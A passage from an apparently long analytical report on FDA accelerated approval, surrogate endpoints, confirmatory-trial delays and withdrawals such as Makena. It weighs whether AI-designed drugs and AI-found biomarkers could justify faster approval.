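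Early promise does help predict a drug's success, then, which supports the AI companies' case. But in this study the evidence of promise came from people who had taken the drug. The FDA grants a Breakthrough designation based on early clinical results, and the benefit score comes from the pivotal trial. Genome targeting is closer to what an AI company would offer, because it reflects what scientists knew about the disease before the trial. Even so, every genome-targeted drug in the sample had already won accelerated approval on results in patients. Tibau and colleagues did not test whether a prediction made before the first human dose would have distinguished the drugs that succeeded from those that failed.

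The Breakthrough result has two other possible explanations. Companies with the designation get intensive advice from the FDA, which may help them run better trials. The FDA also grants both the designation and the conversion, and reviewers impressed by a drug early on may be more willing to accept modest evidence later.

None of the three features identifies failures well enough to replace a confirmatory trial. About one in five Breakthrough indications lost their approval. Two thirds of all the pivotal trials scored low for benefit, yet the FDA converted 72% of the indications supported by those low-scoring trials to regular approval. The nine cases in Liu's study also show that conversion is an easier test to pass than proving that patients live longer or better.

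### How many years of life

Counting indications gives a rarely used drug the same weight as one that hundreds of thousands of people take. Naci and colleagues counted patients instead, using data from Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. They estimated how many people started each drug during the early-access period, which runs from accelerated approval to conversion or withdrawal. Without the pathway, those patients would have had to wait for the drug. Using survival effects from clinical trials, the researchers modelled how long patients would live with the new drug and with the older treatment, then added up the differences. They also added up the differences in drug costs.

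An estimated 178,708 Medicare patients got early access to drugs for the 90 indications. About 45% received a drug for a use in which it extended survival, 48% for one in which trials had found no survival benefit, and 6.5% for one in which the effect was unknown. Together the patients gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of five months each.

Few patients gained close to the average. Three indications produced 68% of the life-years gained: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab alone for lung cancer, and pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab and chemotherapy for lung cancer. In the model, 41 of the 90 indications produced no gain and four shortened patients' lives.

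This lopsided distribution can support either side of the argument about standards. Patients would have lost few years of life if a stricter rule had kept out the weak drugs and still let those three through on time. But if the rule had delayed even one of the three, patients could have lost more than it saved. If Amodei is right that AI will produce more drugs with very large effects, a delay will harm patients more than it has so far, and regulators will have more reason to identify the exceptional drugs early.

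The early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American analysts commonly consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value, but that benchmark is for a year in full health. The cost per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. Medicare spent nearly $12 billion of the total on uses for which trials had found no survival benefit. The model leaves out improvements in quality of life, which would make the drugs look better, and the harm and cost of side effects, which would make them look worse.

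Supporters of the pathway usually cite a larger number. Ágnes Benedict and colleagues estimated in 2024 that cancer patients had gained 263,000 life-years from accelerated approvals between 2006 and 2022. (The match with Naci's cost per life-year is a coincidence.) Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, paid for the study, which its researchers carried out with the consultancy Evidera. *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* combined trial results for 69 treatments that had survival data with figures on how many patients used each one. Like Naci's team, Benedict's counted gains between accelerated and full approval, and it included drugs that companies later withdrew.

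About 911,000 patients received the 69 treatments. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), by the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund, reports a gain of 148,000 to 368,000 life-years, depending on the assumptions. Even *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024), an article defending the pathway in the trade publication BioCentury, calls the number "far from firm", though probably too low.

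Naci and colleagues criticise the industry study for leaving out 47% of the eligible indications, using some trials without randomised controls and not explaining how it estimated patient numbers. Their own main analysis assumes that drugs without survival data add no life-years, so leaving those drugs out would not have changed its total. But the omission does distort any impression of how often the drugs work.

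The two totals are compatible. Medicare covers a little over half of Americans diagnosed with cancer, so doubling Naci's figure gives a rough national total of 150,000 life-years. That total is within the industry study's range, even though it covers nine years of approvals and the industry study covers seventeen. The industry estimate also works out to three and a half months per patient, less than Naci's five. The disagreement is about whether a gain of that size, concentrated in a few drugs, justifies the cost and the number of patients who took drugs that did not lengthen their lives.

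Estimates for a single cancer can differ even more. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, a summary presented to health economists, credits ten breast cancer therapies with nearly 160,000 life-years, of which up to 45%, or about 70,000, could have gone to Medicare patients. Naci and colleagues found 1,648 life-years among Medicare patients with breast cancer. The two analyses covered different drugs and periods, but a fortyfold difference is too large to dismiss. One reason Naci's team gives for its low figure is that early access to the breast cancer drugs that extended survival was brief. Those drugs were converted to regular approval after an average of 16 months, while the drugs that did not extend survival stayed in the early-access period for 36 months.

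### The defence of the pathway

Supporters object that Liu and colleagues presented a lack of proof as proof of failure. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* gives the fullest version of this argument. Its main point is that doctors in confirmatory trials often give the new drug to patients in the comparison group whose cancer gets worse, a practice known as crossover. If the drug works, both groups then live longer and the difference between them shrinks. Crossover is difficult to avoid because denying dying patients a drug that others can get on prescription would be hard to justify.

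Imatinib supports this objection. The FDA converted its accelerated approval to full approval on the basis of progression-free survival, and no company has run a randomised trial designed to show that it extends life. Counting only survival gains from such trials would class one of the most successful cancer drugs in history as unproven. BioCentury also cites multiple myeloma, a blood cancer in which life expectancy after diagnosis has risen from two years to ten. Since 2003 the FDA has approved 17 drugs for it, almost all through accelerated approval. The rise in life expectancy is good evidence that the drugs helped as a group, but it doesn't show which of them did.

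It is unclear how many of the missing survival gains crossover explains. BioCentury gives examples but no count, and neither Liu's team nor Naci's estimated the effect, though their results allow some partial checks.

Naci and colleagues separated drugs with no survival results from drugs whose trials had measured survival and found no improvement. The first group had 33 indications and accounted for 6.5% of Medicare patients, while the second had 30 indications and accounted for 48%. Most patients whose drug had no proven survival benefit were therefore taking one that had been tested for it, although crossover may have hidden a gain in some of those trials.

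Crossover also cannot explain why some drugs made patients worse. It makes the two groups' results more alike, so it can hide a benefit but would not normally make a helpful drug look harmful. Kaltenboeck and colleagues link bevacizumab's failure to extend life in breast cancer to deaths from the treatment. In 8 of the 31 withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues studied, the drug was an immunotherapy given alone, and early deaths outweighed its benefits.

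Quality of life could be a more useful check, because if a drug makes patients feel better, the benefit should appear before many of them switch treatments. But only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials that supported conversion to regular approval had reported on quality of life by the time of conversion. Patients on the new drug did better in 14 of those 35. The defenders are right that evidence is missing for the other 67 trials, but the companies could have collected it. Cliff suggests emphasising survival in cancers that kill quickly and gathering robust quality-of-life data in slower ones, where later treatments make a drug's effect on survival harder to measure.

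The National Pharmaceutical Council adds that many of the drugs Liu counted as failures may work about as well as existing treatments but did not outperform them, often when tested in patients who were less ill than those in the original trial. That fairly corrects headlines claiming that the drugs "don't work", but it is a weaker defence of the approvals, because the pathway is open only to drugs that offer something existing treatments do not.

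Finally, supporters argue that some failures must be accepted in exchange for early access. This must be true to some extent, because if every approved drug succeeded, the FDA would almost certainly be holding back others that worked. About 17% of the Medicare patients in Naci's study took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, which may be an acceptable risk for patients with advanced cancer and no good alternative. But the share had reached 26% in 2020. The harm also depends on how soon a failed drug leaves the market, which varies widely.

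### Regular approval without a trial to follow

Companies can often sell a cancer drug on the basis of a surrogate endpoint without accelerated approval. In July 2026 Brian Shkabari and colleagues published an analysis of 385 FDA approvals of drugs for solid tumours in adults between 2006 and 2025. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* that only a little over a quarter were accelerated. Most were regular approvals, and most rested on surrogates. A company with a regular approval generally does not have to run a confirmatory trial to check whether the surrogate was misleading.

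The evidence behind approvals has also shifted towards earlier measures.

| Share of approvals | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint was overall survival | 40% | 19% |
| Main endpoint was response rate | 10% | 43% |
| Based on a trial with no comparison group | 13% | 37% |
| Based on a phase 3 trial | 84% | 65% |

Shkabari's team argues that the FDA should use accelerated approval more often, because it at least requires the company to confirm the drug's benefit. Some regular approvals based on a surrogate are reasonable, though. Most of these drugs had been tested in a phase 3 trial, and 60% of the approvals were for new uses of drugs that doctors already knew. A long delay in tumour growth may also be valuable in itself. Approvals based on response rates are harder to defend, because response rates predict survival less well than progression-free survival does.

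The current standard, at least for cancer drugs, is therefore lower than a description of the three phases suggests. A company whose AI-designed cancer drug shrinks tumours in a large share of patients may not need a new pathway. Accelerated approval is also not the loosest option available to a regulator, because it requires companies to run a confirmatory trial. That requirement is why there is a record of drugs being converted to regular approval or withdrawn. When the FDA grants regular approval on a surrogate, there may never be a comparable record of how often the agency was wrong.

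### Outside cancer

Liu and colleagues extended their work to other diseases in 2025. They found 50 accelerated approvals outside cancer between 2013 and 2024, about a quarter of the total, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals*. Twelve were for vaccines, 11 were for drugs for neurological diseases and 10 were for drugs for noncancerous blood disorders.

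The FDA had converted 19 of the 50 products, and 3 were withdrawn. The other 28 were still pending, half of them for 3.7 years or more. Only 9 of the 19 conversions rested on a clinical outcome. The other 10 rested on surrogates, and 7 products used the same endpoint for both accelerated and regular approval. So far, 18% of the 50 products have been converted on a clinical outcome. That share will rise as trials finish, so it is too early to compare it with the 43% for cancer drugs, all of which had had at least five years. Liu says in *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) that once a product has regular approval, its maker has little reason to run a clinical trial that might fail.

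Neurological drugs have caused the fiercest disputes, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe three that show different ways accelerated approval can go wrong. Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of boys who cannot make the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. Eteplirsen raised it to less than 1%, but the agency approved it anyway in 2016. Kaltenboeck's interviewees had mentioned such a small effect on the surrogate as a warning sign.

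In 2021 the FDA used accelerated approval to rescue aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Its advisers had voted against regular approval because the trials did not show convincingly that the drug helped patients. The agency granted accelerated approval instead because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Accelerated approval makes sense when clinical results are not yet available, but aducanumab's were already available, and they were weak.

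The third drug, Elevidys, is a gene therapy for Duchenne that costs $3.2 million per patient. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The FDA nevertheless converted the approval to full approval for boys who could still walk, citing gains on secondary measures that families said mattered to them. Several patients later died of liver failure, but Elevidys still counts as a success if accelerated approvals are judged by how many are converted.

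Accelerated approval has produced its best results in HIV and some cancers, where the surrogate was close to the cause of the illness and the drugs often had large effects. The best results have not come from ageing or neurodegeneration, where Amodei most wants new surrogates. In neurology, regulators have had weaker surrogates and have sometimes approved drugs that barely changed them.

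## Checking whether an early measure predicts real benefit

The FDA approved didanosine for HIV because it judged it likely that a rise in CD4 cells would mean healthier patients. It approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease on similar reasoning about a fall in amyloid. Statisticians can use completed trials to test whether early measures like these, called surrogates, predict real benefit. Many surrogates fail the test, and even one that passes for today's drugs may not predict benefit for a new kind of drug.

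### Why correlation is not enough

Doctors often treat operable breast cancer with drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour, and sometimes no cancer is left by the time of the operation. In 12 trials with almost 12,000 patients, women whose tumours had vanished relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But a drug's effect on tumour clearance barely predicted its effect on relapse and death, so a drug that clears more tumours may not prevent more relapses.

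Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, use this case to separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that patients who do well on the early measure also do well later. The second is that treatments that improve the early measure also improve the later outcome. Doctors can use the first claim to tell a patient what to expect, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug needs the second.

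Tumour clearance could satisfy the first claim but not the second because some cancers are easier to treat than others. The easier ones shrink readily and seldom return, whichever drug the patient takes, so some of the women whose tumours clear would have done well anyway. Researchers can adjust for known differences, such as the stage of the tumour, but not for differences nobody has measured.

Doctors also use the surrogate to choose later treatment. If a tumour survives the first drug, they may follow surgery with more aggressive treatment. When that treatment works, it helps more patients in the group whose first drug was weaker, and the difference in survival shrinks. Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important reason why surrogates mislead. Later treatment can hide a real benefit, much as crossover can, so a poor result in this kind of test doesn't prove the drugs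 were useless.

Even when improving a surrogate protects patients, a large improvement in it may bring only a small benefit. Suppose that 30% of women relapse if some tumour remains and 15% if none does, and that clearing the tumour causes the difference. A drug that doubles the clearance rate from 20% to 40% then lowers the overall relapse rate from 27% to 24%. A trial would need more than 6,000 patients to detect that reduction reliably.

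### How a drug can improve the marker and fail the patient

A drug may change a marker of a disease without improving the disease itself. Fluoride once looked like a treatment for osteoporosis because it raised bone density, but patients who took it had more fractures, according to the review *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. The usual explanation is that the new bone was dense but weak.

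A drug may also do harm in a way that the marker does not capture. Hormone replacement therapy improved blood fats in women after menopause, but heart attacks and deaths increased, according to the same review. If the harm grows along with the benefit, patients may gain nothing even when the drug does what its designers intended.

Or the effect on the marker may be real but too small to matter, as critics said of eteplirsen's effect on dystrophin.

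Sometimes an early measure misleads because it is measured poorly. In the BOLERO-2 trial, the breast cancer drug everolimus delayed progression by 6.5 months but did not lengthen life. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* suggests that frailer patients may have dropped out early because of side effects. Researchers stopped counting progression in patients who left, so those who remained on the drug would have looked healthier than the full group.

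### How researchers validate a surrogate

Validation starts with randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each trial, researchers calculate the treatment's effect on each. They plot every trial as a point, with the effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. Then they fit a line, usually giving more weight to trials with more precise results.

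In cancer, both effects are normally hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for death means that patients on the new treatment die at a rate 20% lower than those in the comparison group, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The line has the form

log(hazard ratio for death) = *a* + *b* × log(hazard ratio for progression)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that fit the points best. Researchers take two results from the plot.

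- **R²** is the share of the variation in the outcome effect that the line explains. At 1, every trial lies on the line. At 0, the surrogate effect is no help in predicting the outcome effect. Researchers commonly require at least 0.75 or 0.8.
- **The surrogate threshold effect** is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts some benefit with reasonable confidence. Researchers draw a 95% prediction band around the line and find where its less favourable edge crosses "no effect on survival".

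In *Radiographic Progression-Free Survival and Clinical Progression-Free Survival as Potential Surrogates*, Halabi, Roy and colleagues (2024) applied this method to prostate cancer that has spread but still responds to hormone treatment. New trials in these men need about a decade to measure survival, so the researchers wanted to know whether a trial could instead measure the time until a scan shows progression or the patient dies. Individual records for 6,390 men in nine trials gave them 13 treatment comparisons. Median survival was 4.3 years, and median time to progression or death was 2.4 years.

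Among individual men, time to progression or death was closely related to survival time. The comparison across trials gave an R² of 0.83, above the minimum of 0.75 that Halabi and colleagues had set in advance. The surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.80, so a drug that cuts the rate of progression or death by 30% would be expected to lengthen life. If a drug cuts the rate by only 10%, the prediction band includes no survival gain. The researchers also left out each comparison in turn and predicted its result from the rest, and 12 of the 13 results fell within the predicted range.

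The result is good, but part of the relationship is built in, because 45% of the events that counted towards the surrogate were deaths. The threshold also varied between groups. It was 0.87 in trials of hormone treatment alone and 0.60 in men whose cancer had spread less widely, so predicting longer life for those men would require a much larger delay in progression. The researchers could not calculate a threshold for the trials of docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug.

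Newer hormone drugs have produced hazard ratios of 0.39 to 0.54 for progression, far better than the threshold. But the threshold comes from trials of older treatments, and Halabi and colleagues say the surrogate still needs to be validated for drugs that work differently.

The table compares their result with four others that Buyse and colleagues report.

| Surrogate | Outcome to predict | Trials | R² (95% confidence interval) |
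|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour clearance before surgery, breast cancer | Relapse or death | 12 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Disease-free survival after surgery, HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
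| Progression-free survival on scans, prostate cancer | Overall survival | 9 | 0.83 (0.64 to 0.98) |

A good surrogate can save years. In HER2-positive breast cancer, a fifth of patients had relapsed or died after about six years, but it took about 13 years for a fifth to die. Validation can also go out of date, as the colorectal figures show. The surrogate predicted survival almost perfectly when patients whose cancer progressed had few other drugs to try. As better treatments for those patients became available, survival depended more on what they took next.

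Validation also covers only the kinds of treatment researchers have already tested. Buyse and colleagues warn that a surrogate may fail for a drug with a new mechanism, because such a drug may help or harm patients in ways the older ones did not. Amodei expects some AI-designed drugs to be entirely new kinds of therapy, and even a well-validated surrogate is less reliable for those.

The FDA accepts tumour clearance as a basis for accelerated approval in breast cancer despite the R² of 0.03. Some researchers defend the measure by arguing that 12 very different trials were too few for a fair test. They may be right, but the lack of a fair test is not evidence that tumour clearance predicts real benefit.

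### Irregular heartbeats and the CAST trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress those extra beats, so doctors reasonably expected the drugs to save lives. Researchers ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to confirm this. They enrolled only patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs, so they knew the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, would improve.

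After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the excess came from heart rhythm disturbances, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent these deaths, and the researchers could not explain the mechanism behind the increase.

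A small trial without a comparison group would probably have missed the harm. At the death rates in CAST, about 12 of 150 patients on the drugs would have died within ten months, compared with about five of 150 on placebo. Without the placebo figure, 12 deaths might not have alarmed anyone, because the patients had recently had heart attacks.

Doctors may have drawn too broad a lesson from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the warning to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Similarly, a surrogate's failure in one group of patients is weak evidence about a very different group.

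### CD4 counts and viral load

The Concorde trial tested zidovudine, the first HIV drug, in 1,749 infected people without symptoms. Half took it immediately. The others took a placebo and could start zidovudine when they became ill or, under a later rule, when their CD4 count stayed low. Immediate treatment clearly improved CD4 counts. But *Concorde* (1994) reports three-year survival of 92% with immediate treatment and 94% with deferred treatment, a difference that chance could explain. In each group, 18% had developed AIDS or died.

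Crossover does not explain this result. Although 418 people in the deferred group eventually started zidovudine, that group spent only 16% of the time before serious illness on the drug, compared with 81% in the immediate group. An American trial in people with higher CD4 counts also found that the drug slowed the loss of CD4 cells but did not significantly improve survival. The usual explanation is that the benefit faded as the virus became resistant to a single drug.

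The 1993 editorial *Surrogate endpoints* accepted that a low CD4 count predicted which patients would become ill, but noted that changes in the count did not track illness and death closely enough to be used for comparing treatments. Buyse and colleagues draw the same distinction.

Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, was a much better predictor. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) describes how scientists from companies, universities and government pooled trials with more than 5,000 patients. Patients whose viral load fell early in treatment had a lower risk of illness and death, whatever their CD4 counts, previous drugs or current treatment. In July 1997 the agency's advisers agreed that viral load could support ordinary approval as well as accelerated approval. Companies could seek accelerated approval with about 24 weeks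 of results and ordinary approval with at least 48.

Viral load directly measures the cause of the disease, which probably helped the scientists validate it. But they could do so only because earlier trials had recorded who became ill and who died, and because some of the drugs in those trials worked.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab hinders the growth of blood vessels that feed a tumour. In a trial called E2100, adding it to chemotherapy for advanced breast cancer doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2008 based on the delay in progression.

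Two more trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, found much smaller delays of about one to three months, and neither showed that patients lived longer. The FDA also found no evidence that patients felt better. The drug raised the risk of high blood pressure, bleeding and other serious harms. In 2011 the agency revoked the approval for breast cancer.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest that deaths from the treatment may explain part of the failure. But the surrogate, progression-free survival, was weak from the start. Buyse and colleagues note that it has failed validation in most advanced solid tumours. The first trial had also exaggerated the drug's effect on the surrogate, as first striking results often do. A second trial measuring the same surrogate would have exposed the exaggeration, but only a trial that measured overall survival could show whether patients lived longer.

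### Aducanumab and the later antibodies

The two main trials of aducanumab, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had almost the same design, and the drug removed a large amount of amyloid in both. The company stopped the trials early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. It later analysed the full data and found that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in EMERGE, but no more slowly in ENGAGE. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned after the agency approved the drug in 2021, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

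Trials of three other antibodies against amyloid have since finished. All the trials below measured memory and daily functioning on the same 18-point scale.

| Drug and trial | Length | Points of decline avoided, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE (high dose) | 18 months | 0.39 |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE (high dose) | 18 months | None (0.03 worse) |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 27 months | 0.31, could be chance |
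| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 27 months | 0.19, could be chance |
| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 18 months | 0.45 |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 18 months | 0.70 |

These results support the amyloid surrogate more than the dispute over aducanumab might suggest. Lecanemab and donanemab slowed decline by between a quarter and a third, and gantenerumab, which had less effect, removed less amyloid than its maker expected. The FDA's view that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help now looks defensible. Lecanemab also followed the intended path for accelerated approval. The FDA approved it in January 2023 based on amyloid removal and converted this to full approval that July, after the Clarity AD trial had shown a clinical benefit.

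Doctors disagree about whether patients or families would notice a benefit of half a point on an 18-point scale. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab. The swelling usually caused no symptoms but was occasionally fatal. A regulator could not have judged from amyloid levels alone whether the benefit was worth that risk.

### Can AI supply new surrogates?

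Amodei wants AI to validate biomarkers in large datasets and to develop new surrogate endpoints. A model trained on millions of patient records might well find measures that predict dementia or death earlier than any in use today. But records of past patients mostly show which measures correlate with outcomes, as extra heartbeats, CD4 counts and tumour clearance all did. More records make the estimate of that correlation more precise, but they don't show what happens to patients when a drug changes the measure.

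To predict what happens when a drug changes a measure, a model needs data from treatments that have changed it, preferably including some that also changed the outcome. Almost no such trials exist for ageing. No drug has yet been shown to lengthen healthy life in people who are merely old, so a plot of drugs' effects on an ageing surrogate against their effects on healthy life would have hardly any useful points. Alzheimer's has a few, but they range only from no benefit to a small one. A line fitted to them is a poor guide to the benefit of a drug that removes twice as much amyloid or works in a different way. So the evidence needed to validate a surrogate is scarcest in the fields where a surrogate would save the most time.

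AI has so far helped most with the labour of validation. In *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to find trials and extract their results. The surrogate was having no myeloma cells detectable at a sensitivity of one in 100,000. Patients who reached that point did far better than those who did not. But across 19 trials, the R² was 0.71 for predicting progression-free survival and about 0.6 for overall survival, both below the 0.8 that the researchers required. An earlier analysis of 15 trials had found an R² of 0.70 for progression-free survival. AI lets researchers repeat such an analysis quickly whenever new trials finish, but they still have to wait for the trials.

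Ren and colleagues also used AI to reconstruct individual patients' records from published survival curves. This is a clever way around companies' reluctance to share data, but the reconstructed records cover only patients the original trials followed.

The FDA treats this myeloma measure much as it treats tumour clearance. Its advisers voted 12 to 0 in 2024 to accept the measure for accelerated approval, but did not call for it to replace progression-free survival, according to *Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma*. The FDA has since approved a drug called iberdomide based on the measure, but *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care* cautions that the trial has no results yet on whether patients live longer.

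In December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified an AI tool for drug development for the first time, so companies can use it for a stated purpose in their trials. The tool, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver causes inflammation and scarring. It uses an existing scoring system, and a pathologist must accept or reject each score. The developers trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists. The European Medicines Agency has also qualified it, and found that one pathologist using it gave more consistent readings than the usual panel of three. The model is locked, and a major change may require qualifying it again.

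AIM-NASH addresses measurement error, and more consistent scores could make trials smaller. It does not show whether an improved biopsy result predicts fewer liver transplants and deaths. Regulators could accept it after comparing its scores with those of experts. To give a new surrogate for dementia the same standing as viral load, they would have to compare its predictions with what happened to patients in trials.

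AI companies could reply that a powerful model need not rely on correlations, because it might model the disease well enough to identify which changes matter. Statistical methods for estimating cause and effect already exist, but as Buyse and colleagues point out, they depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. A better model of biology might make those assumptions more believable. But the doctors who prescribed flecainide also had a believable account of cause and effect, so a regulator would still want the kind of back-testing that Hassabis proposes.

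If a company picks molecules because an AI model predicts that they will improve a marker, it will tend to find molecules that are very good at improving that marker. Some will do so by treating the disease, and others by a route that does nothing for patients. The harder the company searches, the less it can assume that an improvement in the marker predicts benefit to patients as it did for older drugs.

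Some obstacles to validating surrogates have little to do with intelligence. Teslo agrees that AI can help find surrogates, but says the effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years because of scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque process at the regulator. Any company can use a surrogate once someone has validated it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the work. Regulators could reduce these delays now by requiring companies to share patient-level data and setting clear deadlines for their own decisions.

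In HIV, researchers had effective drugs before they had a validated surrogate. If AI produces a drug that greatly slows dementia, a trial with a clinical endpoint could show the benefit with fewer patients than the amyloid trials needed. Researchers who had collected blood samples and scans during that trial could then check which early changes correlated with the benefit. After several such trials, regulators might approve later drugs of the same kind on a surrogate alone, but the first drugs would still need trials showing that patients declined more slowly.

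## Whether the missing evidence arrives and failed drugs leave

Accelerated and conditional approval work only if the company finishes the trial it owes and the regulator removes the drug when the result is bad. Otherwise, the temporarily lower evidence standard becomes permanent for that drug.

### How often the trials run late

By the end of 2021, 104 of the FDA's 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. According to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general, 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials five to nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the two large public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021.

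The one-in-three figure understates how often companies miss their deadlines, because many of the other trials were not due yet. The medical news site ConsultantLive describes a study of 100 confirmatory trials that companies had finished, or should have finished, by September 2021. Of these, 54 were late. Half of the late trials eventually finished, typically about a year after the deadline. Companies missed the deadline for 46% of the cancer drug trials and 93% of the others, though the second figure is based on only about 16 trials.

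Some delays are nobody's fault. BioPharma Dive lists changes in the standard treatment and in the drug's ownership among the main causes. If doctors stop using the treatment given to a trial's comparison group, researchers may have to redesign the trial.

Still, a drug whose result is pending after five years is, on average, less likely to prove effective than one approved last month. Among cancer drugs that the FDA converted to regular approval, Tibau and colleagues found that those shown to lengthen life took a median of 2.2 years to be converted, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. A large effect can show up sooner, and a company with good results has good reason to submit them quickly.

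### Why a drug on sale is harder to test

The company in the running example would need 2,000 patients for its full trial. Recruiting them will be harder once patients can get the drug by prescription and avoid the risk of a placebo. The company also has less to gain from the trial once it can sell the drug. *Policy Recommendations for Strengthening the Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Parikh, Kurian and colleagues, 2025) reports on prescriptions for more than 63,000 cancer patients. Use of a drug rose by 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by only one point after conversion to regular approval. The company therefore has most of its sales before the trial results arrive, so a good result would add few sales and a bad one could end them.

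Small companies can have the opposite problem, needing the money that approval brings to pay for the trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 living Americans. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, Stealth planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive only on approval. A rule that the trial must start before approval is hard on such a company, even if it fully intends to run the trial.

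Drugs whose confirmatory trials had begun before accelerated approval reached a final decision much sooner. The table gives median times from the two studies by Tibau's team.

| Outcome for cancer indications | Trial under way at approval | Trial not under way |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to regular approval | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Withdrawal | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

The withdrawal figures are uncertain because they rest on only 31 cases and the ranges overlap. Tibau and colleagues report that the middle half of withdrawals took 2.8 to 6.3 years with a trial under way and 2.7 to 9.8 years without one. The age of the approvals may also explain part of the difference, if companies in the programme's early years were slower both to start trials and to withdraw drugs. But the conversion figures, which rest on 102 cases, show a difference in the same direction, and the recruitment problem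 is a good reason to expect one.

### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was a weekly injection of a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone. Doctors gave it to pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, 36.3% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo. The trial was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier. In February 2011 the FDA gave Makena accelerated approval because fewer premature births were reasonably likely to mean fewer sick babies, and required a second trial, PROLONG, to check.

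Makena then became standard care in the United States, and few American women would risk getting a placebo. According to the review *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*, only 22% of participants in PROLONG were American, while 61% came from Russia and Ukraine. The trial was nearly four times as large as the first and found no benefit. Premature birth rates were 11% with the drug and 11.5% with placebo, and 5.6% of babies in the Makena group had serious complications, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group.

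Covis, which owned Makena by the time of the hearing, used the foreign recruitment to challenge the result. It argued that the women in PROLONG had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first trial, so the drug had less to prevent. The argument was reasonable, but the FDA's staff tested it by grouping the women in each trial by race, earlier births and other risk factors, and found no group in which the drug worked better. The first trial also had a weakness, an unusually high rate of premature birth in the placebo group.

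The drug stayed on sale throughout the dispute. Witten (2023) describes the sequence in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it. Its outside advisers then voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit. They voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug was effective, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market while the company ran another trial.

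At the hearing, Covis said that a new trial would be easier to run with Makena still on sale, and offered to restrict the label to women at higher risk in the meantime. The patient representative on the panel disagreed, saying of joining a randomised trial, "if this was on the market, I would find a way to get it". Another adviser worried that women would not volunteer to take a drug the FDA had just removed. Both effects are plausible, but recruitment for PROLONG is direct evidence that keeping a drug on sale makes enrolment harder.

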